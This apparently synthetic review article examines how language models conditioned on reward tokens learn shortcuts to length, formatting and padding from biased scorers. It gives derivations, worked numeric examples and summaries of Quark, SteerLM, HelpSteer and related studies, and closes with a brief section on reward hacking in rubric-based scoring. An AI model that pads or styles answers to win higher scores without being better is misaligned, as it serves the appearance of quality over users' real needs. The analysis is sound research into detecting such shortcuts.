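# Length, verbosity and style shortcuts in language models conditioned on reward tokens

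## How reward-token conditioning works and what counts as a shortcut

Reward-token conditioning trains a language model on responses of mixed quality, each preceded by a reward token that indicates the quality score the response received. The token may be a special symbol, a number or an ordinary word such as "Excellent". After training on enough labelled responses, the conditioned model can take a prompt and a reward token and produce the kind of response that followed that token in training. Users supply the token for the score they want (the requested score), which is normally the highest.

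The scores come from a human rater or, more often, another AI model. If this scorer gives higher marks to long, heavily formatted or confident answers, the conditioned model can learn to associate the top token with those traits as well as with quality. Few studies have measured this directly. Much of the related evidence concerns scorers alone or models trained by reinforcement learning, and neither kind settles how a conditioned model behaves.

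*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of putting labels in front of text back to 2017, before today's chatbots, and illustrates it with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source from the words so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can tip it into Reddit style. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it. Reward tokens work the same way, but label the text's quality instead of its source.

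### From scores to reward tokens

The usual scorer is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a typical design, a language model with one added linear layer. This layer computes scores as weighted sums of the model's internal representation at the end of the response.

There are two common ways to train it. One uses human ratings: in *HelpSteer2* annotators marked each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and the reward model learned to predict those marks. The other uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has chosen the better one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, give the standard loss for pairs:

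$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

This formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the result. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, as *HelpSteer2* points out. The paper also warns that reward models trained on pairs sometimes associate length with quality, because longer responses are more often helpful, though not always. This warning is about reward models, not language models conditioned on reward tokens.

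A raw score is a decimal number, which developers have to convert into tokens they can put before a response. Some round the number and write it out. Some set a threshold and use one token for scores above it and another for scores below. Others divide the range of scores into score bins and give every response in a bin the same token.

### The Quark recipe

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes a full training method that uses score bins and runs in a loop. One aim was to make GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, write less toxic text.

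1. The original model writes continuations for about 85,000 prompts from a collection that researchers built to provoke toxic replies.
2. A scorer rates each continuation. Lu and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google service, and a scale from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic).
3. The program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into $K$ bins of equal size, which makes each bin a quantile. In this experiment $K$ was 5. Each bin has its own reward token, from $r_1$ for the lowest scores to $r_5$ for the highest.
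4. The program puts the bin's token in front of each example, and the model trains on examples from all five bins.
5. The model writes new continuations, this time with $r_5$ in front of the prompt. These join the pool, the program sorts everything again, and the loop repeats.

A response's bin depends only on its rank within the pool. A mediocre response gets the top token in the first round if the rest are worse, and may lose it later when better ones are added.

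Step 4 maximises the following quantity, averaged over bins and examples:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and the term grows as the model gives more probability to each token that came next in response $y$, given the prompt and the reward token $r_k$. The model also learns where to stop this way, so if responses in the top bin run long, it learns to stop late after $r_5$.

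The second term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position $t$ it compares the next-token probabilities of the original model $p_0$ with those of the model in training:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows when the new model gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the original. The coefficient $\beta$, 0.05 in the toxicity experiment, sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps the text fluent. It also slows a drift towards longer answers, as it does any other drift from the original model.

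Lu and colleagues tested the recipe by drawing 25 continuations for each test prompt and measuring how often at least one was toxic. The recipe cut this rate from 52% for the original GPT-2 to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for a model they trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Their ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, bear more closely on shortcuts. When they trained only on the top bin, toxicity fell further, but the text became much less fluent and the variety of word pairs dropped by almost half. The low bins therefore let the model learn from weak text without copying it when the top token is present. They also supply the contrast that gives the top token its meaning, and nothing in the training loss restricts that contrast to quality. Using more bins lowered toxicity too, because it raised the average score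 in the top bin. By the same logic, if the scorer is biased, using more bins should leave the top bin with more of whatever the scorer overrates. Lu and colleagues did not test that, but they warn that their models inherit the biases and limitations of Perspective API.

Length shortcuts can also depend on whether the program sorts outputs across all prompts or within each one. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) adapted the recipe to summarising Reddit posts. They sampled 96 summaries per post and computed the bins separately for each post, a change they call crucial for training. A likely reason is that scores are not comparable across prompts, as *HelpSteer2* notes. In a global ranking, prompts that draw high scores fill the top bin. If those prompts also call for long answers, the top token becomes tied to length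 because of the prompts alone. Sorting within each prompt prevents this, but it doesn't correct for a scorer that favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

### Other ways to write the label

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) moved the labels into pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from raw text. They put a "good" token before each sentence or line of code whose score passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, leaving 1% unlabelled. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" token. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

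*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) labels each conversation by the model that produced it instead of scoring individual responses. The researchers used about 70,000 user-shared conversations, some 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5, and gave each source its own conversation template. They gave GPT-3.5 examples a tenth of the weight in training and always used the GPT-4 template after training. When they trained without separate templates, the average win rate on three benchmarks fell from 77.3% to 60.5%.

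*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) conditions a model on several ratings at once, a practice known as attribute conditioning. It trains one model to rate responses from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, toxicity and humour, and a second model to write responses given those ratings. A user can set each attribute separately. The label set in *HelpSteer2* includes verbosity.

In Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues rescale the scores from each of several reward models to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then write them into the prompt to one decimal place. They train the model on these prompts, then on its own best-scoring responses. A formula converts a user's priorities, such as helpfulness over humour, into the scores to request. Unlike bins, numbers let a user request a score above any in the training data, and Yang and colleagues see potential for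 the model to extrapolate to such scores.

Labels can also be words. Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the five bin tokens with "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". They also tried free-form comments from GPT-3.5 as labels, but this failed to align the model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since made free-form comments work in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, matching or beating strong methods that rely on numerical rewards. Researchers have also added target scores to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The newest descendant of the good and bad tokens is Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, which has 844 labels that describe a passage's features rather than grade it.

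### How this differs from reinforcement learning

Most chatbot developers use a reward model in another way. In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual objective, which for a single score per response comes to:

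$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score of the model's own responses, minus a penalty for distance from a reference model. The score has no target value, so if an extra paragraph adds a tenth of a point, training pushes the model to add it, and then another, until the penalty outweighs the gain. A reward-conditioned model is instead trained by imitation. When prompted with the top reward token, it imitates the responses that carried that token in training. If those averaged 200 words, nothing in the training loss rewards raising the average to 400.

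However, the difference is one of degree. Luo and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model conditioned on positive feedback also solves a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response draws positive feedback. This reward cannot exceed zero because a probability cannot exceed 1, so making a response longer gains nothing once it is certain to get the top label. Raw scores have no such ceiling in general.

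Repeated rounds of sampling and training further weaken the contrast with reinforcement learning. In Quark, the model samples under the top token, the new samples raise the score needed to enter the top bin, and the next round trains the model to imitate the samples that still qualify. Toxicity fell in every bin over training, so each token came to stand for a lower level of toxicity. Lu and colleagues classify Quark as a reinforcement learning algorithm. If the scorer gives longer text higher scores, length could also increase from round to round, which can't happen in a single pass over fixed data. A finding about one kind of training therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

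### What counts as a shortcut

A surface feature is a property of a response that can change while its content stays the same. Length, formatting, hedging and tone are the usual examples. A shortcut is a learned link between a reward token and a surface feature that remains when actual quality is held fixed. In symbols, let $S$ be the surface feature and $Q$ the actual quality. A conditioned model has a shortcut if, for some level of quality $q$,

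$$P(S \mid x, r_{\text{high}}, Q = q) \neq P(S \mid x, r_{\text{low}}, Q = q)$$

The condition on $Q$ makes the definition useful because good answers are sometimes longer for legitimate reasons. Consider four possible answers to the prompt "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" Suppose a model has written 100 answers to this prompt, and a scorer sorts them into a high and a low bin. The counts below are invented for illustration, and "padding" means words that add no information.

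| Answer | Written | High bin, scorer ignores padding | High bin, scorer favours padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right: "1989." | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Padded and right: "Great question! I am happy to help. The year in which the Berlin Wall fell was 1989." | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| Short and wrong: "1991." | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Padded and wrong: the same padding, with 1991 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 56 |

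Both scorers make mistakes, and they are equally accurate, with 48 of the 56 answers in the high bin correct for each. Both also put a larger share of padded answers in the high bin than in the low bin. The scorer that ignores padding has 61% in the high bin and 36% in the low bin, while the scorer that favours padding has 73% and 20%. A developer who checked only accuracy and average length would see good accuracy and longer answers with either scorer, and could not tell whether anything was wrong.

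Comparing only the right answers across bins distinguishes the two cases. When the scorer ignores padding, two thirds of the right answers are padded in both the high and low bins, and a quarter of the wrong answers are padded in both. The high bin contains more padding only because it contains more right answers, which this model padded more often than wrong ones. A conditioned model that reproduced these bins would write longer answers when asked for the top score without having a shortcut. When the scorer favours padding, a model that reproduced its bins would have a shortcut, because the bins differ even among equally correct answers. In the high bin, 75% of right answers and 63% of wrong answers are padded, against 33% and 16% in the low bin.

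The comparison needs a measure of quality that does not come from the scorer. If researchers use the scorer's marks as $Q$, a padded answer counts as better because of its padding, and the comparison cannot detect the shortcut. Quality is easy to check when the answer is a date, but checking advice or an essay takes careful human judgment, or pairs of answers that researchers have written to differ only in style.

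Some features are surface features for one prompt and content for another. Extra lines in a mathematical proof may be steps the argument needs, in which case deleting them would make the answer worse. The "probably" in "Probably 1989" conveys information if the evidence is doubtful, but is a matter of style if it is added out of habit.

A shortcut is also distinct from a bias in the scorer. A scorer that favours long answers may create no length shortcut if all the training answers to a prompt are about equally long, since the model then has no difference in length to associate with the tokens. A shortcut can also arise without a biased scorer. In OpenChat, no scorer marks individual answers, and a poor GPT-4 answer carries the same label as an excellent one. The model can therefore learn any habit of style that distinguishes GPT-4's conversations from GPT-3.5's as part of what the better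 label means, whether or not anyone preferred that style.

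## What theory predicts when the scorer is biased

If the scorer favours a surface feature and the training answers differ in that feature, Bayes' rule implies that even a conditioned model that learns its task perfectly will have a shortcut.

### A perfect model copies its scorer

*HelpSteer2* derives how a perfectly trained conditioned model behaves. Let $y$ be a response, $x$ a prompt and $a$ the label in front of the prompt, in this case a reward token. Then

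$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is how often $y$ occurs among the training responses to the prompt, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the scorer gives $y$ the label $a$. The denominator is the same for every response, so it only sets the scale. The model therefore reweights the training responses by how likely the scorer is to give each one the requested label. Actual quality has no term of its own in the formula, so it matters only to the extent that it affects the scorer's label.

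Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the denominator:

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid a, x)}{P(y_2 \mid a, x)} = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_1)}{P(a \mid x, y_2)} \times \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The invented Berlin Wall counts follow this rule. The scorer that favours padding put 36 of the 40 padded right answers in the high bin (90%), but only 12 of the 20 short right ones (60%). Padded right answers outnumbered short ones 2 to 1 before scoring. Multiplying that ratio by 90/60 gives 3 to 1 under the high token, and multiplying it by 10/40 gives 1 to 2 under the low token. A larger model or longer training would only bring the output closer to these ratios.

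Ordinary training reaches this target when the labelled examples follow the same distribution as the formula. *HelpSteer2* notes that in general they don't, so a model may follow its labels loosely. The paper's remedy, SteerLM 2.0, builds the right-hand side of the formula explicitly. A separate language model supplies $P(y \mid x)$, and the reward model's marks, converted into probabilities, supply $P(a \mid x, y)$. An earlier conditioned model $Q'$ then writes ten responses per prompt, and training weights each by

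$$w = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{Q'(y \mid a, x)}$$

The correction gives more weight to responses that the earlier model wrote too rarely. This helps a model that follows its labels poorly, but any bias in the labels is also in $P(a \mid x, y)$, so the correction makes the model reproduce that bias more faithfully.

The same formula appears in related work. *BRAIn* (2024) uses it with a single yes-or-no label for whether a response is good. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive it in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* for models that imitate recorded actions labelled with the return, the total reward that followed. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to several returns at once.

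### A worked example with quality and length

A small linear model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much length a biased scorer can add. Suppose the responses to a prompt vary in quality $q$ and length $l$. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The scorer gives

$$r = q + \beta l + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 0.25. Here $\beta$ is the weight the scorer puts on length, unrelated to the KL coefficient in Quark. For normal variables, the expected quality and length at a given score are

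$$E[q \mid r] = \frac{1 + \beta\rho}{V}\,r, \qquad E[l \mid r] = \frac{\rho + \beta}{V}\,r, \qquad V = 1 + \beta^2 + 2\beta\rho + 0.25$$

where $V$ is the variance of the score.

With a biased scorer ($\beta = 0.5$) and no natural link between quality and length ($\rho = 0$), the score's variance is 1.5, so a request two standard deviations above the mean is a request for $r = 2.45$. A perfect conditioned model then raises expected quality by 1.63 and expected length by 0.82. The answers are better, but they are also longer, solely because of the scorer's bias. Better answers at the top score are therefore not evidence against a shortcut.

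Of the 2.45 points, 1.63 come from quality, 0.41 from length and 0.41 from noise. The noise is luck in the original scoring and would not repeat, so the model's new answers would average about 2.04 if the same scorer marked them.

Now suppose the scorer ignores length ($\beta = 0$), but better answers tend to be longer ($\rho = 0.25$). *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a reason to expect this link. People often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and thorough explanations take more words. Requesting a score two standard deviations above the mean still raises expected length by 0.45. Among answers of equal quality $q$, however, expected length is $0.25q$ whatever the score.

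In general, the extra length per point of score at fixed quality is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\rho^2)}{\beta^2(1-\rho^2) + 0.25}$$

This is zero exactly when $\beta$ is zero, provided quality and length are not perfectly correlated. The table adds two more cases. The middle columns show the change when a user requests a score two standard deviations above the mean.

| Scorer's weight on length ($\beta$) | Correlation of quality and length ($\rho$) | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Extra length per point of score, quality fixed |
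|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.72 | 0 | −0.76 |

As the requested score rises, an unbiased scorer ($\beta = 0$) and a mildly biased one ($\beta = 0.26$) produce the same increase in average length and almost the same increase in quality. Only the biased scorer creates a shortcut, but average length doesn't reveal it. When the scorer penalises length, average length stays the same because the penalty cancels the natural link between length and quality, yet the model still has a shortcut towards short answers.

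Both signs of $\beta$ occur in real scorers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies, from the first uses of human feedback on language models to the present, in which reward models' scores rise with length regardless of content quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older type of reward model rewards verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it. These findings concern only the scorers. Developers who subtract length from scores before training are trying to bring $\beta$ to zero, but they can also overcorrect and make it negative.

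### Which measurements can identify a shortcut

Comparing answers of equal quality can mislead if the measure of quality is noisy, even when it is independent of the scorer. Suppose the scorer ignores length and $\rho = 0.25$, so there is no shortcut, but researchers judge quality with a rater whose marks are as noisy as the scorer's. Holding the rater's mark fixed then reduces the rise in length only from 0.45 to 0.25, because the score still carries information about quality that the rater missed, and better answers are longer. More than half of a harmless rise would therefore look like a shortcut.

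Matched pairs of answers avoid this problem. *One Bias After Another* uses mathematics questions because a solution can be shortened or extended while its answer stays correct. A language model rewrote correct answers into verbose versions averaging 477 words, and the researchers compared how reward models scored the two versions. They want a scorer in which length makes no difference when correctness is fixed, rather than one that is neutral about length overall. In the linear example, comparing matched pairs measures $\beta$ directly.

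Matched pairs could also test a conditioned model without asking it to write anything. Take a long answer $y_1$ and a short one $y_2$ with the same content, and compute the probability that the model gives to each under a high token $h$ and a low token $b$. For a perfectly trained model, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid h, x)}{P(y_2 \mid h, x)} - \log\frac{P(y_1 \mid b, x)}{P(y_2 \mid b, x)} = \log\frac{P(h \mid x, y_1)}{P(h \mid x, y_2)} - \log\frac{P(b \mid x, y_1)}{P(b \mid x, y_2)}$$

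The term $P(y \mid x)$ cancels, so a general tendency to write long answers doesn't affect the result. If the scorer treats the two versions alike, the difference is zero. However, probabilities for answers written by researchers may be a poor guide to what the model writes on its own.

### Why training rewards any use of the token

Castillo and colleagues prove a result that explains why a conditioned model uses its labels at all. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ the response and $A$ the reward token. A model that ignores the token cannot bring its average loss per response below $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the response given the prompt. A model that uses the token can reach $H(Y \mid X, A)$. The gap is the mutual information between response and token:

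$$I(Y; A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A) = \sum_t I(Y_t; A \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

The sum on the right splits the gap across the positions in the response. Each term measures how much the reward token improves the model's prediction of the next word, beyond what the prompt and the preceding words already reveal. The same improvement lowers the loss equally whether the token signals a correct answer or a long one.

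For quality $Q$ and a surface feature $S$, the chain rule separates these two kinds of help:

$$I(Q, S; A \mid X) = I(Q; A \mid X) + I(S; A \mid X, Q)$$

The last term is zero if the labelled data contain no shortcut and positive if they do. In the linear example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, and with the score itself as the label, the total is 0.90 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Quality accounts for 0.55 and length at fixed quality for 0.35. A model that learned everything about quality and nothing about length would miss more than a third of the available gain. Over a 200-token answer, 0.35 nats is less than 0.002 per token, which is a small incentive, but it recurs across the training set.

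The result also implies that a model should rely more on its labels when the preceding text is less informative. Castillo and colleagues tried to increase this reliance by splicing together segments from different documents. In models with about 400 million parameters, splicing strengthened steering at the highest setting by 12.2% without changing fluency. It appeared to weaken steering in comparison models without a separate channel for labels. The labels in these experiments describe features of a passage, so the results only indirectly support the same effect with reward tokens.

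A further claim is that models learn easy features, such as length, before they learn quality. If so, a shortcut could appear even with an unbiased scorer. Take $\beta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.25$ again. A half-trained model that could vary length but not quality would still lower its loss slightly by writing longer answers after a high token, since length alone carries 0.03 nats of information about the score. Unlike the shortcut that follows from Bayes' rule, this one would be a training failure, and further training could remove it.

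*Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, offers some general evidence for the claim. It reviews work showing that neural networks learn simple statistics first. They learn the averages of each class, then how pairs of variables vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Language models first learn how common each word is, and soon after, which word tends to follow which. The average length of answers under each reward token is a similarly simple statistic. But *Position* also raises the possibility that models favour patterns because they are frequent, and that simple patterns just happen to be common. If so, models would learn a stock opening such as "Great question!" early because thousands of answers share it, and length might have no special priority.

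*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that such features are easy to find in direct preference optimisation when the better and worse answers come from two different models. For some pairs of models, the difference in length alone is a trivial shortcut. A simple classifier given only style features other than length, such as bold text, separated the two models' answers with scores of 83% and 100% on two datasets, where guessing would score 50%. These results show that the features are available, but they don't show when a model learns them, and the paper does not study conditioned models.

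The claim is plausible but unproven for reward tokens. Quality has an advantage, since in the example with an unbiased scorer it carries 0.80 nats of information about the score, far more than length does. Researchers could settle the question by saving copies of a conditioned model throughout training and measuring the gaps in length and quality between outputs for its high and low tokens. Even at the end of training, the model may still control length better than quality, because it can nearly always write more but can't produce right answers to problems it can't solve.

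### One round and many rounds

After one round of training, a conditioned model can go no further than the style of its top bin. With five equal bins, responses in the top bin score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. In the linear example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, a perfect model prompted with the top token raises length by 0.57 and quality by 1.14. Ten bins would raise these to 0.72 and 1.43. Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise find that conditioning on a high return is much like imitating only the best recorded examples, and that those examples limit what the method can achieve.

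Repeated sampling removes this limit. Suppose a developer replaces the Berlin Wall answers with new ones generated under the high token, scores them, and trains again. If the scorer keeps treating each kind of answer as before, every round multiplies the odds of padding among right answers by 1.5. Over three rounds, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 3, 4.5 and then 6.75 to 1, which raises the padded share from 67% to 75%, 82% and then 87%. After ten rounds it is 99%.

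Ranking responses into bins can make this worse. Once nearly every answer to a prompt is right, the program still has to fill a top and a bottom bin, but the answers differ little except in padding and noise. Later rounds therefore increasingly select for style.

Quark's loop keeps earlier samples, which slows this drift. An ablation by Lu and colleagues shows how much resampling can amplify the property being scored. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 18.3% when they drew new samples from the original model throughout, and 3.5% when they drew them from the current model under the top token. Removing the KL penalty lowered this only to 3.1%, so at its usual setting the penalty barely limited movement towards higher scores. These results come from a conditioned model, but they concern toxicity, and length might respond differently.

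SteerLM 2.0 also repeats its rounds, but it shouldn't compound a bias in the same way. Its target always uses the same $P(y \mid x)$, from the model before conditioning, and it weights the samples to correct for whichever model wrote them. More rounds should therefore bring the model closer to a fixed target. Average response length went from 1,444 characters to 1,523 after one round and 1,472 after two, so it did not grow steadily. But the requested verbosity was fixed throughout, which makes these figures a weak test of what a quality label alone would do.

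General theory about retraining also predicts amplification. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if a reward model picks the samples for each round, retraining maximises the expected reward. Its experiments, on synthetic data and small images, show that the process amplifies the reward model's biases. Mixing some real data into every round can keep the process stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' tastes shift towards what the models produce. With only user-selected synthetic data, whichever output starts with an advantage eventually dominates, while enough reference data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. None of these models are conditioned on reward tokens, but the selection step resembles training on the top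 bin alone. A developer could reasonably add reference answers to each round, as long as the labels on those answers don't carry the same bias.

The most direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who conditioned a model on written feedback. In each round, the model wrote answers conditioned on positive feedback, received new feedback on them, and trained on the result. When the requested feedback included praise for conciseness, answers became shorter over training and the loss became unstable. The researchers suspect a loop in which short answers receive approving comments that make the next answers even shorter. After they removed feedback about length, answers grew steadily longer, which they attribute to the value of extended reasoning in mathematics. The experiment shows that changes in length can compound in a conditioned model, but its feedback mentioned length explicitly, whereas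 a reward token would carry the preference without stating it.

Length can also drift for reasons unrelated to the scorer, so a change in length over several rounds is not enough to show that the scorer caused it. Luo and colleagues note that training on a model's own samples introduces a length bias when the loss averages over tokens in the usual way. A different averaging scheme raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.7 percentage points.

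### Requesting scores that are rare or absent

Users normally request the highest score, which may also be the rarest. In the linear example, about 2.3% of responses score at least two standard deviations above the mean. Among 100,000 training responses, about 135 would score more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about three would score more than four above it. A model trained with exact scores as labels therefore has very few examples to learn from at the top of the range. Grouping the scores into bins with equal numbers of responses avoids this problem.

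Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. If $\alpha$ is the smallest probability of the requested return in the data, then the shortfall of the trained model compared with a perfect one satisfies

$$J_{\text{perfect}} - J_{\text{trained}} \le \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

$J$ is the expected return, $L$ is the average error left after training, and $H$ is the number of decisions. $C$ measures how far the situations the model encounters can differ from those in the data. For a chatbot that gives one whole answer to each prompt, with scores between 0 and 1 and prompts like those in training, both $H$ and $C$ are 1. The bound is then $5\sqrt{2L}$ when a fifth of the data has the requested score, and $1{,}000\sqrt{2L}$ when a thousandth does. This is an upper limit, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

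Their experiments on a simulated navigation task show that the problem can occur in practice. The training data came from a random walk, and a penalty zone surrounded the goal. Walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the zone than they gained, so positive returns were very rare. Return-conditioned models failed to achieve positive returns in this setting, but performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal and high returns were common.

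If a score never occurs in the data, $P(a \mid x, y)$ and $P(a \mid x)$ are both zero, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their result to feedback that can occur in the training data. For any other score, the output depends on how the model extends the patterns it has learned. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) tested this in a simulation with a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for images. The achieved reward rose almost in line with the requested reward while requests were modest, then fell as requests moved further beyond the data. By then, the generated samples were no longer realistic.

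Nobody has established how such requests affect the length of a language model's output, but there is reason to expect length to rise more easily than quality. A model trained on data in which both quality and length increase with a numerical score may extend both trends. Its knowledge and skill limit how far quality can rise, but length can keep increasing until the model reaches its maximum output.

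The effect of an extreme request also depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. In the linear example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, quality rises twice as much as length, however high the request. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and requesting them brings little quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets usefulness keep growing. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, which makes a complete loss of quality at high requests less likely. Length could still rise steadily,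 as the linear example predicts.

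## Evidence from the scores: which surface features go with high labels

This section covers only the scorers, not the conditioned models that learn from their scores. The scorers are human raters, reward models and AI judges (language models prompted to grade answers). Most automated scorers favour bold text and lists and penalise hedging. Scorers differ on length, with some favouring long answers and others marking them down.

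### Length in human ratings

Two NVIDIA datasets use the same rating scales but different annotation procedures. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had a 43-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 annotators rated each response on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity here means the amount of detail, so a high score is not a criticism.

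*HelpSteer2* kept the scales but changed almost everything else. At least three people marked each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Annotators marked the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep their marks consistent. The researchers kept the three sets of marks that agreed most and dropped prompts where large disagreements remained. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round of collection to 0.79 in the final data (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

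| Correlation with rated helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Characters in the response | 0.20 | 0.08 |

*HelpSteer2* interprets the lower figures for verbosity and complexity as a sign that these features swayed annotators less. That is plausible, but the responses and prompts also changed. The responses came from a wider range of stronger models, plus some human writers, and averaged 1,493 characters instead of 497. The prompts came mostly from chatbot users, whereas many of the earlier ones were business tasks with a reference text. Extra detail is more likely to help when most answers are terse, so the link could have weakened even if the annotators had worked as before.

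A correlation also depends on how much the marks vary, and in the second dataset verbosity marks varied less and helpfulness marks varied more. Allowing for this, an extra point of verbosity went with 0.27 extra points of helpfulness in the first dataset and 0.10 in the second. That is still a large fall, but smaller than the correlation's drop from 0.26 to 0.06 suggests.

Even a weak correlation between length and helpfulness can make responses in the top bin longer. If both roughly followed normal distributions, the most helpful fifth of responses would be about 117 characters (23%) longer than average in HelpSteer and about 126 characters (8%) longer in HelpSteer2.

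Much of this extra length may be legitimate. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. Among responses with the same correctness mark, verbosity barely predicts helpfulness. One explanation is that detailed answers contained more of the relevant facts, which the annotation guidelines count towards correctness. Another is that annotators gave long answers higher correctness marks because they looked thorough. The same annotators gave both marks, so we can't separate the two explanations using these data.

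### Length in automated scores

The best-known early evidence on length in reward models is a plot in *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference dataset, used it to score 4,000 chatbot outputs, and plotted the scores against the logarithm of length. Scores rose strongly with length. They suggest that annotators leaned towards longer answers and that the reward model learned this as a shortcut. However, the outputs differed in content as well as length, so the longer ones may also have been better.

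AI judges may favour longer answers more than people do. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared several preference datasets. In one, where users of a public chatbot site voted between answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In another, judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36%. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the choice of judge may not explain all of the gap between 20% and 36%.

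Newer scorers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that an AI judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 such criteria by what they require. Some require an answer to contain something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. These presence criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other faults, carried 8.6%.

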